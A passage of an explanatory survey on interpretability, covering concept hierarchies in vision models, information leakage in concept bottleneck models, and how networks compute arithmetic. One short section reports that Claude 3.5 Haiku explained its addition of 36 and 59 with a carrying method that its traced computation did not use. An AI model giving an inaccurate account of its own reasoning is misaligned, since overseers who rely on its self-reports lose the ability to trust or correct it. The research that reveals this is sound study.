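Each column of W is a pattern of units that represents one concept, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop. When a concept looks like a jumble, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeats the procedure on an earlier layer. The idea is that later layers merge different things that belong to the same class, while earlier layers keep them apart. Repeating this produces a tree of concepts and sub-concepts for each class.

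To test the trees, volunteers tried to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. Other volunteers succeeded 61.1% of the time for concepts and 67.0% for sub-concepts. Both groups also compared a crop with its concept and its sub-concept, and said the sub-concept fitted better about three quarters of the time. This is weak evidence, because a smaller group of similar crops will usually fit any of its members better. CRAFT does not measure how much a sub-concept contributes to its parent inside the network.

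*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) adds the missing links between concepts in different layers. For one class, it divides the images into segments at each layer and groups segments with similar activations into concepts. It then tests, for each segment of a later concept, whether moving the earlier layer's activations slightly towards an earlier concept would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which it would.

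For "tow truck", VGG-16 had a concept that looked like a wheel on a road, with links from earlier concepts for wheels and asphalt. This concept resembles the car unit that Olah and colleagues traced to windows and wheels, but here the method found the links automatically, and each concept could involve many units. Across several networks, the last layer usually had about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for its background.

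The link's strength measures how often the effect is positive but not how large it is, so an earlier concept that helped slightly on every segment would have a link with the maximum strength of 1. As a check, Kowal and colleagues suppressed randomly chosen concepts in four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This suggests the concepts matter for the class, but it does not test any particular link between a parent and its sub-concept.

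### Reading a hierarchy from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are another way to deal with ambiguous units. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained one on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet category containing them all. Coverage is the share of the ImageNet classes in that category that activated the feature. One feature in layer 24 was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, so its coverage was 0.119.

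In layer 36, 90 of the 12,288 features (less than 1%) exactly matched a category of several classes, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. So some broad concepts have their own features, even in a model trained without class labels. However, members of these categories tend to look alike, so a feature for a shared appearance would get the same score. The measure also heavily penalizes small errors. A feature active on all 118 dog breeds and one car would have a coverage of only about 0.12, because a category containing all of them would include nearly every class.

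Coverage assesses one feature at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how parent and child features should behave together. If "tennis racket" is active, its parent "tennis" should be active too, usually at least as strongly. When "tennis" is active, one of its children should often be active as well. Parent and child activations should also rise together.

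Grandien and colleagues applied these criteria to several kinds of autoencoder trained on visual data. The features were generally a sensible basis for a hierarchy, but the relations between them were often poor, mainly because of absorption. Besides the familiar form, in which the parent feature switches off, they found a softer one, in which it only weakens. For example, if the activation of "tennis" falls from 3 to 1 as that of "tennis racket" rises from 1 to 3, both features stay active, so a test that only checks whether the parent is active would miss the weakening.

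*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it, and compares the sets. The paper shows why a hierarchy can fail if it is built directly from overlaps, by calling one feature the parent of another when the first is active on all the second's inputs and more.

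In a ReLU autoencoder, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose pictures of kittens lie at 2 on a line and pictures of cars at 5. If one unit is active above 1 and another above 4, every unit active on kittens is also active on cars, so "car" looks like a kind of kitten. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data whose groups had no parent-child relations. Units for groups near the centre covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while those for outer groups covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. The apparent hierarchy came from the positions of the groups and the shape of the units.

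They also tested the reverse case, in which a true hierarchy exists, using autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The concepts were the opening letters of words and word fragments, so "starts with st" always implies "starts with s". For each concept, they took the units active on at least 70% of its examples and chose the one active on the fewest inputs. Only 0.8% of 58,104 parent–child pairs had correctly nested units. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts had the same unit. Letters are an odd kind of concept, but weekdays gave similar results. They had their own units, which were often not nested within the unit for "time".

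Combining units can identify a concept more accurately than using one alone. On pictures from ten ImageNet classes, the best single unit in one ReLU autoencoder identified tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 score of 0.45. Requiring five units to be active together raised the score to 0.77. Whether combinations are needed depends on the autoencoder's design, though. For 12 of the 15 picture and text concepts tested, the best result overall came from a single unit in a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations for each input.

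Overlaps are more informative when the larger unit, the candidate parent, is active on few inputs. In the language model, when the larger unit was active on less than 1% of inputs, 70% of the pairs were a real category and its member, such as news media and CNN. But 87% of the smaller units lay inside a larger unit that was active more often than that.

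## Testing whether the classifier relies on the concept itself

A unit can match its label on every picture and still pass the classifier other information. The scores in the previous section compare activations with concept labels, so they don't measure how later layers use those activations.

### Two species, one concept

Suppose a model has to tell crows from gulls in a set of pictures split equally between the two, and its only concept is "has wings". Every bird has wings, so the concept's true label contains no information about the species. But joint training also adjusts the concept unit to reduce class errors, and its activation might settle at 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for gulls. Suppose also that the crow score is 0 and the gull score is 10a − 8, where a is the activation.

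| Picture | Activation for "has wings" | Gull score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.7 | −1 | crow |
| gull | 0.9 | 1 | gull |
| crow, after a user sets "has wings" to 1 | 1 | 2 | gull |

Both activations, 0.7 and 0.9, count as "present", so the model gets every concept and every species right. Its explanation for both species is "has wings", which is true but can't explain how it tells them apart. The information in the difference between the two activations is leakage. When a user correctly confirms the wings, the model classifies every crow as a gull and accuracy falls to 50%.

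Researchers described the problem soon after Koh and colleagues revived bottleneck models. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits two groups with the early evidence. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a classifier can exploit continuous activations in this way. The same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to show that an accurate concept detector may rely on pixels unrelated to its concept. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to concept lists that do not fully determine the class. They also tried rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the classifier.

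Rounding would solve the crow problem, but it doesn't always work. If a detector found wings on gulls but missed them on crows, the rounded values would still separate the species. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in rounded concepts, though less than in unrounded ones, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025).

### Measuring the extra information

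Most recent measures use mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y before anyone knows anything else. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the list of true concept labels and ĉ the list of activations. For the crows and gulls, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the class from the labels and another to predict it from the labels and activations together, then compare their average log losses. On artificial data, the estimates generally followed the amount of leakage the researchers had built in. A few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

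Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give each concept its own score for concepts-task leakage (CTL), and each pair of concepts a score for interconcept leakage (ICL):

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The CTL of "has wings" is 1, the maximum. If the model also had the concept "black feathers", which alone separates crows from gulls, the measure of Makonnen and colleagues would drop to 0, because the true labels would then determine the species. The CTL of "has wings" would still be 1. CTL is therefore better for finding a faulty unit, while the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is better for checking whether the whole concept layer contains information missing from the labels.

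In a hierarchy, ICL can count a parent concept's dependence on its sub-concepts as leakage, even though the design intends that dependence. Suppose half of all pictures contain vegetables and a fifth contain onions. The true labels then share information worth 0.28 on this scale, which ICL subtracts. Now suppose the "onions" unit makes no mistakes, and the "vegetables" activation is 0.9 for onions, 0.7 for other vegetables and 0.1 otherwise. The shared information rises to 0.70, so the ICL is 0.42. A parent computed from its most likely sub-concept could easily behave this way if onions were easier to recognise than carrots.

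Parisini and colleagues show that accuracy reveals little about leakage. They trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both models predicted essentially every concept and class correctly. When the researchers replaced the activations with the true concept values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow. The CTL and ICL scores distinguished the two models.

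Across bottleneck models trained on birds, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with this kind of loss, compared with 0.44 for the earlier purity measure of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. On pictures of skin lesions, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.06. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final layer too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

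Debole and colleagues use a simpler score, based on how much better a linear classifier does with the predicted concepts than with the true ones. They illustrate the problem with a "young" unit that helps a model predict "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) leaves some known properties off the concept list and measures how much the model's internal representation reveals about them beyond what the concept labels reveal. It also adds a penalty that pulls each concept's activation towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else the picture shows. In the table, "revealed" is the average share of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that the representation removes.

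| Model | Objects, revealed | Objects, accuracy | Birds, revealed | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| bottleneck with strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

For the objects, the class is the object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about it. The bottleneck model's 99.9% accuracy must therefore come mostly from leakage. On birds, the penalty lowered class accuracy by only four points, probably because the listed attributes already identify most species. Concept accuracy barely changed, so the penalty removed extra information without making the concepts much harder to recognise.

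### Replacing the concepts with random phrases

An easier check is to replace the concepts with meaningless ones and train the classifier again. If accuracy stays the same, then accuracy can't be evidence that the model uses the concepts' meanings. Wang and Paschke did this with phrases of one to five random dictionary words. LaBo is the flat model with chosen phrases, and their Concept Flow Model is the tree.

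| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, chosen | Tree, random | Tree, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| birds | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

On ImageNet, the flat model performs as well with nonsense phrases as with descriptions of the classes. It uses 1,000 phrases there, while CLIP's vectors have only 512 coordinates. On birds, where it uses 400 phrases, the choice of phrases makes a 13-point difference.

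Wang and Paschke summarise the comparison as the relative gain over random phrases:

gain = (accuracy with chosen phrases − accuracy with random phrases) / accuracy with random phrases

On CIFAR-10, the gain from using chosen phrases instead of random ones is 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. The tree gains more almost entirely because it is less accurate than LaBo with random phrases, since both models are about equally accurate with chosen ones.

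A large gain could also come from how the phrases were selected rather than from the model using their meaning. Wang and Paschke select the tree's phrases from a longer list by how well they separate the training pictures. In a separate experiment, they picked phrases at random from the language model's list, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3%, compared with 92.3% for the selected phrases. The lower figure is closer to the 76.5% for dictionary nonsense, so much of the gain may come from selection. A stricter control would apply the same selection to a long list of random phrases.

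### How many random concepts a tree needs

Wang and Paschke explain these results with Proposition 4.1. Suppose the image vectors have d coordinates and a linear classifier can separate all the classes. With random concept vectors, a flat bottleneck very probably keeps the classes separable once it has on the order of d concepts. A tree with m branching points needs on the order of d concepts at each, or md in total.

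The claim about flat bottlenecks follows from basic algebra. If C is a matrix whose rows are d random concept vectors, the concept scores for a picture z are s = Cz. Random vectors are almost never linearly dependent, so C has an inverse, and any weighted sum of the original features is also a weighted sum of the scores:

w · z = (C⁻ᵀw) · s

For example, if there are two features, z₁ and z₂, one phrase might score z₁ + z₂ and another z₁ − z₂. Half the sum of the two scores is z₁, whatever the phrases mean.

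The claim about trees has only an informal argument behind it, and several of its assumptions are doubtful.

A linear classifier that can separate individual classes can't always separate groups of them. If cats lie at 1 on a line, cars at 2 and dogs at 3, a linear classifier can give each class its own stretch of the line, but no single cut separates cats and dogs from cars. A branching point that has to make this split would fail even with all d features.

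Using d random concepts is sufficient but not necessary, because groups that lie far apart can remain separable with far fewer. In Wang and Paschke's experiment, a flat model reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10 with 64 random phrases and 92.6% with 512.

The factor m applies only if every branching point has its own phrases. A single set of d random concepts preserves all the information in the picture's vector, so every branching point could use the same set, and the tree would need d concepts in total. The tree reached 88.9% with 64 phrases at each of four branching points, close to the flat model with 64 phrases, but 76.0% when 64 phrases were divided among the four. These results fit the proposition, but a tree that used the same 64 phrases at every branching point would have tested whether the branching itself makes any difference.

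The proposition assumes that concept vectors are spread evenly across all directions, which may not be true of CLIP's vectors for dictionary phrases. Even if the proposition holds, the trees in the main comparisons have only four or five branching points, so the extra protection against random phrases is only a factor of four or five. Random phrases work less well in larger trees. When Wang and Paschke divided 60 random phrases among the branching points, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.4% with one branching point to 54.1% with nine.

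The algebra applies equally to accurate descriptions of the classes. A branching point with fewer than d real phrases passes on less of the picture's vector, but the proposition doesn't determine which part, so the score for "fur texture" could still reflect the background.

### Overwriting and removing units

Interventions, in which a person enters true concept values, test the classifier directly. If accuracy drops as the person enters more of them, the classifier was relying on something other than the concepts. Parisini and colleagues consider this drop a reliable sign of leakage in bottleneck models, but they warn that good results do not rule leakage out.

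Concept embedding models, for example, are trained with simulated corrections, which rewards them for putting more class information into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the true label. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on a bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. Correcting "white wings" could improve the prediction partly because the new vector contains information about the species. HiCEM uses the same kind of vectors, so its improvements after corrections could also come partly from class information.

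In a hierarchy, overwriting a sub-concept can also show whether its parent depends on it, provided the correction procedure doesn't itself change the parent. In Deep-HiCEM, the model from *Digging Deeper*, a rule can mark the parent as present when a user confirms a sub-concept. But the model computes the parent's probability from preliminary vectors, before it reaches the sub-concepts. Without the rule, changing "apples" would alter the vector for "fruit" but not its probability. A fair test would therefore leave the rule out.

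Removing a unit shows whether the classifier needs that unit, not whether it needs the concept. Setting "has wings" to zero for the crows and gulls gives a gull score of −8, so the model classifies every bird as a crow and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This makes wings look essential, though they never helped to tell the species apart. In the flower prototype, the part detector that had learned the wrong task could also have passed this test, because the layer above had adapted to it.

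The opposite result, where removing "onions" leaves "vegetables" unchanged, is just as hard to interpret. The parent may not use that unit, or other units may supply the same information because of interconcept leakage. Debole and colleagues describe a more informative version of the test, in which the classifier keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage.

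### Changing one thing in the picture

Overwriting a unit's value does not test whether the unit recognises the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes confirming a concept, by correcting its value in the model, from manipulating it, by editing the input.

*SUB* (2025) tests bottleneck models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute differs from what is normal for the species. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The best model, a concept embedding model, recognised it 45.7% of the time, although the models had up to 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The models seem to have learned which attributes usually occur together, much like the joint model that Ngo and colleagues tested on new combinations of parts. Some models were good at leaving out the replaced attribute, which a unit that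 never activates would do perfectly, but they were often poor at recognising the new one.

Synthetic pictures may also differ from photographs in other ways, which could explain part of the drop, but people had no difficulty with them.

For a parent and its sub-concepts, a single edit isn't enough, because the two should respond differently. Starting from a picture with onions and no other vegetables, the correct responses would be:

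| Edit | Onions | Carrots | Contains vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the onions with carrots | falls | rises | stays high |
| remove the onions | falls | stays low | falls |
| change the worktop | no change | no change | no change |

An "onions" unit that actually detects vegetables would fail the first edit, and one that detects a particular recipe might fail all three. The software behind PseudoKitchens could produce such sets of pictures. Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark, which has a similar structure, contains drawings of robots with either pointed or flat feet, with five subtypes of each. Researchers can leave a subtype out of training, so they could check whether a "pointed feet" unit recognises a kind of pointed foot that was not in the training images.

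Edits test what the units respond to, but not how the network computes the parent. "Contains vegetables" could pass all three edits without using the onion and carrot units. A researcher could check this by removing the onions from the picture while overwriting the sub-concept units with their old values. Any fall in the parent's activation must then come through a path that bypasses those units.

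### Checking where the evidence comes from

Some concepts occupy a known part of the picture, and a unit for such a concept should ignore the rest. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, test this in three ways. The harshest looks for the most damaging change outside the concept's region:

maxₓ′ |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ matches x everywhere inside the region of concept j

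Here gⱼ is the activation for concept j, and the final score is the average over all concepts. A high score may only mean that carefully designed noise can fool the network, as it can most networks.

A milder test compares real pictures that have the same label for a concept and records the largest difference in activation. The concept's own region can also differ between these pictures, so a "wing" unit with an activation of 0.95 on a spread wing and 0.6 on a folded one would look faulty even if it used only the wing.

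The masking test covers one region of an image with a constant colour and measures how much a concept's activation changes. If covering the petals lowers the "petal" activation from 0.9 to 0.2, the relevant region has an effect of 0.7. If covering the leaf lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, the irrelevant region has an effect of 0.3, when it should have almost none. Raman and colleagues found that areas outside the relevant region affect concept predictions in many commonly used models, even on datasets where those areas don't help to predict the concept. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tries to prevent this by adding training losses that tie each concept to its most relevant regions.

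A unit can use the right region and still leak information. The activations of 0.7 and 0.9 for "has wings" could reflect the colour of the wings, and the unit would still pass every test of location. These tests also can't distinguish a parent concept from its details, because "wing" and "striped wing" occupy the same pixels. The masking test only compares concepts whose regions don't overlap, so it could show that the "petal" unit depends on the leaf, but not that the "striped wing" unit responds to any wing, striped or not.

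### Leakage as the price of an incomplete list

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a fault and proposes accepting "benign" leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. Leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting a concept.

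The clearest way to separate them is a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that the classifier reads alongside the named concepts. The gain in accuracy can be large. *Digging Deeper* reports results for one type of bottleneck with and without a side channel:

| Dataset | Named concepts only | With side channel |
|---|---|---|
| digit addition | 16% | 53% |
| drawings | 54% | 73% |
| birds | 65% | 73% |
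| animals | 95% | 96% |
| kitchens, second version | 12% | 48% |

The danger is that the classifier ignores the named concepts altogether. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures class errors after all concepts have been set to their true values:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

This rewards the classifier for using the values a person would enter, and leaves the side channel to supply the rest. The test model, with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained without leakage. It recognised the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did (a ROC-AUC of 0.937 against 0.939), and improved when users corrected its concept values.

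For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two leak-free models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. So the side channel did not displace the named concepts. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the small weights contribute to each score. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the small weights often determine the answer.

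Another of these experiments weakens the case for judging models by their response to corrections. It shows that a network can learn to use the concept values people enter without being equally good at recognising those concepts itself. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an otherwise ordinary network and used L_int to train the network to respond when true concept values replaced those neurons' activations. Training did not require the neurons' own activations to match the concepts. Corrections still improved accuracy, although the neurons' average ROC-AUC was only 0.81.

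Parisini and colleagues are less willing to accept leakage where mistakes could cause serious harm. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode this in "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. A side channel would avoid that problem, but the doctor still couldn't see why the recommendation differed between two patients with the same concept values. Measuring the model's accuracy with the side channel switched off would at least show how much of its performance the named concepts can explain.

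A hierarchy can hold some of the missing information in a more readable form. If "vegetables" has no sub-concept for courgettes, a HiCEM may learn to activate "onions" for them. An extra unit for "other vegetables", trained on pictures that contain a vegetable but none of the listed ones, would let the model label courgettes accurately, although the unit would still combine several vegetables.

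## What units do in networks that calculate

Units are easier to check against concepts in arithmetic than in vision. People may disagree about whether a wing is striped, but a program can determine whether the sum of any two numbers is even or ends in 5, so researchers can compare a unit with an exact label on every possible input. They usually start with a network that has already learned to calculate without concept labels and look for the parts it uses.

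### Adding by rotation

One of the best-understood examples is a small network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions. Trained on 30% of all pairs, it eventually got nearly all the others right.

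The network turns each number a into an angle, represented by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. It then combines the two numbers using trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With 12 positions, one step is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with these values is 90 degrees, or three steps. The wrapping happens by itself because angles repeat every 360 degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a turn of 370 degrees, which ends in the same place as a turn of 10 degrees.

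Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. With 30-degree steps, however, the neighbours 2 and 4 score almost as high as 3. Adding the scores from a second step size, such as 150 degrees, separates them:

| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | 30-degree steps | 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
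| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network with 113 positions used five step sizes, or frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of them from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%.

Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula left accuracy unchanged. A person who inspected one of these neurons would find a wave pattern rather than a number or a sum. The cosine of the sum is a direction, meaning a weighted total over many neurons. For one of the frequencies, 44 neurons contributed to it.

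### Narrow rules in single neurons

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their neurons look different. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama3-8B. For a problem such as 226 − 68, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

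Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concern, for example, whether a number is even or which digits it contains.

Several rules together can determine an answer that no single one determines alone. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result ending in 8, and a third to every result that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons both add points to 158, 168 and 178, but the third adds one only to 158 among these, so 158 wins with three points.

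Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Many answers probably stayed correct because of the remaining rules. On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score less, even though there were slightly more of them on average.

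The researchers wrote the list of rule types after looking at the activations, and they warn that it may reflect human ideas more than how the model calculates. With enough types to choose from, some will match a neuron by chance. The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained, because a neuron that detects a result between 150 and 180 depends on an earlier rough subtraction.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that a common set of these neurons is important whether the same calculation is presented as symbols, Python code or a short word problem. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the shared neurons' activations could be copied from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected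 almost none.

The copied activations come from late layers and may already contain the answer. The result therefore supports the claim that the same neurons write out the answer in every format, but the earlier steps could differ. The labels were also less stable across formats than the neurons were. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons in the largest model matched the same types of rule in all three formats.

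### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at directions instead of single neurons. They studied three language models adding numbers from 0 to 99, and found that each number's vector is close to a combination of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value grows steadily with the number, while the others go around circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Two of the circles correspond to properties a person could name. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with T = 10, and the circle with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

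To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix version of the right number's vector. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector and 3.1 for a fit that used powers of the number instead of circles. Removing the helix from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

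GPT-J then seems to add in stages. Attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the same trigonometric identities as the clock network, but they could not isolate this step. The helix was a less complete description of the model's numbers in other tasks. For "if x − a = 0, what is x?", the helix version of a raised the correct answer's score by 4.6, compared with 6.7 for the model's own vector.

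The helix and the narrow rules could describe the same computation, since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(cos(36° × (a − 6)) − 0.9). Its activation is 0.1 when a is 26, where the cosine is 1, and zero when a is 25 or 27, where the cosine is 0.81. This neuron follows the rule "ends in 6", but its input is the number's position on a circle. But Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

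### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced a way to follow a calculation from one part of a network to the next. The method trains a replacement model that imitates the original but uses sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, in place of its often polysemantic neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features.

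For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features stand roughly for "add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60", then "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

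The estimate can be several units off without making the answer wrong. But if it fell to 89, then 85 would be closer to it than 95, and the two paths together would favour the wrong number.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no such procedure when they traced its computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation is therefore not a reliable source of names for its internal parts.

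The last-digit feature also works outside ordinary sums. It was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. The network can also use one result to calculate another. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 support the answer 9 but also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27.

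These examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captures only a small part of the model's computation.

### Variables and word problems

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) examines a network that adds variables modulo 23, meaning that totals wrap around to 0 after 22. Given x₉₁ + x₈₈ + x₅₅, attention in the first layer identifies the names of the variables. Attention in the second layer fetches their values from earlier equations, and the last layer of neurons adds them. All three steps are familiar from school algebra, but a whole layer or its attention carries out each one, rather than a single unit.

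Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found something similar in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their problems, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and the owner uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, then sells the rest for $2 each. They propose that the model sets aside the story, plans the calculation (x − y − z) × u, fills in the numbers and computes 18.

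Probes at the position just before the answer supported three of the stages. Names from the story stopped being readable at layer 22. The numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy, and the final answer was readable by layer 80, with 93% accuracy.

The plan was harder to test because it had no single correct label. For example, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 and 16 × 2 − 7 × 2 are different plans with the same answer. Qu and Gomes instead swapped activations between pairs of problems that differed by one operation. Replacing the question's activations before layer 22 had its full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 only 21% of that effect remained, which suggests the model had formed its plan by then.

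They also identified 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that seemed to carry the plan. Switching these off reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model normally solved, and 91% of the sampled failures involved wrong or missing operations. Switching off the same number of heads outside those layers left accuracy at 98%, so the experiment shows that this part of the network matters, but not that these heads matter more than others within it.

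The labels for individual heads were less reliable. Qu and Gomes used problems that the model got wrong after they added an irrelevant sentence. Some heads pushed the model towards using that sentence, and others pushed against it. Doubling the output of the heads that pushed against it corrected 51% of the failed problems. But doubling the output of the heads that pushed towards it also corrected 33%, compared with 19% for random heads. A head's measured effect on one word was therefore a poor description of its whole role.

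There is little evidence beyond these tasks. Naganna and colleagues leave algebraic manipulation to future work, and there appears to be no comparable study of the units in a network that writes proofs.

### Clean parts, unfamiliar lines

The networks differ in what their parts are and in how easily a person could have named them beforehand.

| Network | Parts | Would a person have named them? | How they combine |
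|---|---|---|---|
| clock network | directions, with most neurons tied to one frequency | only with some knowledge of waves | two angles form the angle of the sum |
| language models, narrow rules | single neurons | many of the rules, but not the collection | their effects on the answer's score add up |
| language models, helix | directions | last digit and evenness, yes | two helices form a third, in an unknown way |
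| Claude 3.5 Haiku | features of a replacement model | yes, roughly | size and last digit together fix the answer |
| Llama-3.3-70B, word problems | layers and groups of attention heads | yes, from theories of human problem solving | each stage uses the result of the one before |

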